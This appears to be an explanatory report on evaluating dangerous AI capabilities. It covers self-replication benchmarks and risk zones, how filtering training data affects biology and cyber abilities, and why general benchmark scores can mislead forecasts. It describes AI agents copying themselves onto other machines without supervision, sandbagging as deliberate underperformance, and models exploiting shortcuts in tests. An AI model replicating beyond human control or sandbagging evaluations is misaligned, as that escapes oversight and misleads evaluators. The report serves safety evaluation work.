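*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The agent has to copy its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its application code and the software environment it runs in.

A full trial of self-replication outside a closed environment would be unsafe because the evaluators might lose control of the copies. In April 2025, AISI therefore published RepliBench, a benchmark that tests the component skills separately.

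Evaluators can run the whole sequence more safely between their own machines. But this doesn't test whether a model can get and keep access to other people's computers, whose owners might notice the copy and delete it. The Shanghai definition covers making a working copy, which is easier than making one that survives.

The number of tries matters even more for self-replication than for a cyberattack, because every copy can make further copies. Suppose an attempt succeeds 35% of the time, as in the ten-step example with one try per step. If each copy makes two attempts before someone shuts it down, it leaves 0.7 successors on average, and the copies will die out. With three attempts it leaves 1.05, and the number of copies will tend to grow. Tests of component skills can help estimate the success rate, but the number of attempts depends largely on how quickly people respond.

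Shanghai AI Lab assessed 18 models up to July 2025 and sorted their risks into three zones. Green meant that routine monitoring was enough, yellow meant that stronger safeguards were needed, and red meant that developers should suspend development or deployment. For self-replication, most models were green, some reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) were yellow, and none were red. The yellow zone begins at an early warning line, so a model can be rated yellow without evidence that it could spread across the internet.

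These ratings are probably out of date. The same assessment put every model in the green zone for cyberattacks, and 17 months later newer models were breaking into Zero Energy. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would grow about twelvefold in 17 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend. An agent that had to get access to other people's machines before copying itself would need some of the same cyber skills.

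## Training that separates general ability from hazardous ability

Evaluators who use general benchmark scores to forecast a dangerous ability assume that the two rise together. The two usually do, because developers train most models on broad collections of text that include biology and computer security. But a developer can leave the hazardous material out, and anyone who downloads a model can train it further on a single subject. In either case, a formula fitted to ordinary models may mispredict the dangerous ability.

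### Models that never read about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test the effect of removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model was trained on the full collection of text, and the others on text with those documents removed. For these others, the researchers used some of the remaining text twice so that every model had the same amount of training.

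The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a hazardous-biology list, which amounted to 8% to 9% of all documents. In the last stage of training, a milder version added a more careful check, which restored nearly half of the documents the list had flagged.

The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. On stricter versions of the test, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. But they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general benchmarks, which covered common sense, reading comprehension and 53 school and university subjects outside biology.

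An observational scaling law would therefore predict the same level of hazardous knowledge for the filtered and unfiltered models, because their general scores are nearly the same. A forecast from training compute would do no better, since the models are the same size and were trained on the same amount of text. Both methods would overestimate the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Such a false alarm is less harmful than a missed hazard, but it shows that a model can have ordinary general scores without the hazardous knowledge that usually goes with them.

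### Questions that a model can answer without biology

O'Brien and colleagues needed stricter versions of WMDP because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original, only a few points below their unfiltered model. Test writers often make the right answer longer than the wrong ones because it has to be precise. Someone who has never baked could probably pick the right answer to "Why does dough rise?" from "salt", "heat", "flour" and "yeast gives off gas, which the dough traps".

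To find such questions, the researchers showed three other models only the answer options. They discarded the 405 questions that all three answered correctly, which left 868 of the original 1,273. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions (1,273/4³).

The researchers also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them and pick the one that looks most like a right answer. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice.

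A model that uses shortcuts to answer test questions can know less than its score suggests. Meta's Code World Model scored 78% on the biology part of WMDP. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 71% of the answers. If it instead chose the longest option, and this worked 46% of the time, it knew only about 59%.

A failed experiment suggests that training can also improve a model's use of shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on false information about biological threats, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents should not teach a model true facts, so the researchers suspect that biology-themed text helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

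The researchers also built their filter partly from documents that came with WMDP, so the filter and the test cover similar topics. The low scores are good evidence that the models lack the knowledge WMDP tests, but weaker evidence that they lack other hazardous knowledge.

### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model may score badly because it lacks the knowledge or because something stops it from using the knowledge. To find out which, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Their scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Models that had learned the material and were then trained to suppress it recovered it much more easily. The filtered models therefore seem to have lacked the knowledge. In other models, a low score may instead reflect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

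A model that lacks the knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model's score on a test taken from memory is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with a search tool.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought this mattered less than it seemed, because a person with a search tool could find the information without the model. O'Brien (2026) later disagreed, writing in a forum post that the earlier view relied too much on the chatbots of the time, and compared the problem with programming. O'Brien knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. Someone who could find the relevant papers might similarly benefit from a model that can read and apply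 them.

O'Brien now thinks the original paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

### Why halving the biology data had no visible effect

OpenAI got a different result with gpt-oss-120b, which it released for anyone to download in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets in training. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this reduction in biology data. The two models had similar scores on general benchmarks, so gpt-oss should have done worse in biology if the reduction had worked, but it did about as well as o4-mini.

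This is a weaker experiment than *Deep Ignorance*, because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways that affect their biology scores. O'Brien adds that Anthropic got results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance* with a different method, and finds these hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Nobody has established why the results differ, so the following explanations are conjectures.

The simplest explanation is that half of the data was enough. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer drops each document with a probability of one half, at least one copy survives 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰). A filter that caught 99% of the documents would remove all ten copies about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If OpenAI kept every document and showed them to the model less often, no fact would have disappeared.

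Size and reasoning may also matter. The gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a larger model may need fewer examples to learn a fact. It was also trained to reason at length before answering, unlike the *Deep Ignorance* models, so it may be able to work out some answers from general scientific knowledge. If this explanation is right, filtering will work less well on stronger models, as O'Brien expects.

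The tests also differed. WMDP mainly tests knowledge of facts, whereas several of OpenAI's tests require a model to identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. A model could learn much of what it needs for such questions from text about ordinary laboratory biology, which a filter for hazardous text would mostly leave in the training data.

### Filtering in a much larger model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since tried filtering in a model about 400 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*, though for cybersecurity rather than biology. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had already shown that general scores can be misleading. The model scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). But when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),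 tested whether it could turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, it scored 32% (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), while the leading US models averaged 76% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

Kimi K3 helped with these tasks without objecting, so refusals don't explain the gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation (training a model on another model's answers) as a possible cause, but this too is conjecture. Kimi K3 also lagged in mathematics, so the popular benchmarks may simply have overstated its general ability.

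Moonshot gave the model further training to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. The model steadily improved at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities during this training, although Moonshot had not tried to teach it hacking (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept the general coding tasks.

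Moonshot then compared this version with one trained without the removal. In an internal test on recently disclosed vulnerabilities, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the filtered version solved 81.0%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered version still did much better than Kimi K3.

| Model | Parameters | What the developers removed or reduced | Effect on tests of hazardous ability |
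|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 6.9 billion | Documents with at least two hazardous-biology terms, throughout training | Scores close to guessing |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | Some hazardous text, and about half of several biology datasets | None visible from halving the biology data |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 trillion | Security material in the later stages of training | 81.0% instead of 90.5% |

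The three cases in the table differ in subject and in how much the developers removed, as well as in model size, so size may not be why filtering worked less well on the larger models. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, so the new model probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security.

Cyber skills may also be harder to filter out than biological facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. A model that has never read about a virus can't easily deduce its properties, but a model that is very good at programming already has much of the skill needed to exploit a bug.

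Coding scores are an unreliable guide to hacking ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. But Moonshot ranks its model's cyber capability below that of closed models that had been available for at least three months.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as aiming not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with downloadable models. Like Meta's argument for releasing Code World Model, this aim doesn't show that the new model is safe.

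### Specialised training

Further training on one subject can have the opposite effect to filtering, raising a narrow ability while barely changing general scores. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that a skilled, well-funded attacker might achieve. Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level in both fields.

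| Tests | Specialised gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
| Biology, SecureBio's tests | About the same on average |
| Cybersecurity puzzles | Worse |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero |

The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of long-form questions, the released model refused every question and so scored zero, while the specialised version did better than human experts. A forecast from general benchmarks would have missed this change because OpenAI's training targeted particular skills in a model that already had extensive general training.

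In cybersecurity, specialised training made little difference. The small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw were general ones, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Weak general ability was therefore the main obstacle, so general scores may have been a better guide to hazardous ability in cybersecurity than in biology. This may no longer be true of newer models, which are much better at long tasks.

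OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from downloadable models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model. The study provides the kind of evidence that Meta lacked for Code World Model.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss may still have underestimated the worst case. The specialised training used fairly small datasets, and OpenAI did not restore the hazardous documents it had filtered out earlier. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for important steps, so the comparison with o3 is an inference from proxy tasks. On the other hand, OpenAI did not give competing downloadable models the same training. With it, those models might have scored higher, which would make the risk added by gpt-oss smaller than it appeared.

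Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds. If every new model is slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even though no single one adds much.

### Which models a formula covers

A formula fitted to past scores holds for models trained in much the same way as those that supplied the scores. Suppose a formula fitted to ordinary models predicts that a model with a certain general score will get 50% on a test of hazardous knowledge, but a model trained on filtered data gets 26% with the same general score. Testing more ordinary models would make the formula more precise but would not reduce this 24-point error.

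Adding filtered models to the data could make matters worse by leading evaluators to underestimate the ordinary models, which are the more dangerous group. If half of the models with that general score were filtered, the best single prediction would be 38%, which is 12 points too high for the filtered models and 12 points too low for the ordinary ones.

Kearns argues that general scores mainly reflect model size. If so, they can't separate filtered models from unfiltered ones, because filtering changes what a model knows without changing its size.

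Evaluators can predict hazardous ability more accurately by including a test of the hazardous field among the formula's inputs. Code Llama's extra training, for example, is obvious from its programming score but not from its general-knowledge score. A test of the field would also reveal most filtering of training data, though not what a model could do with a search tool or after more training.

Knowing how developers trained each model would also help. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed companies' public statements in 2025 and found that several developers of leading models said they filtered harmful material from their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the effect. Maier suggests asking other developers for a comparison like Moonshot's, with and without the filtered data.
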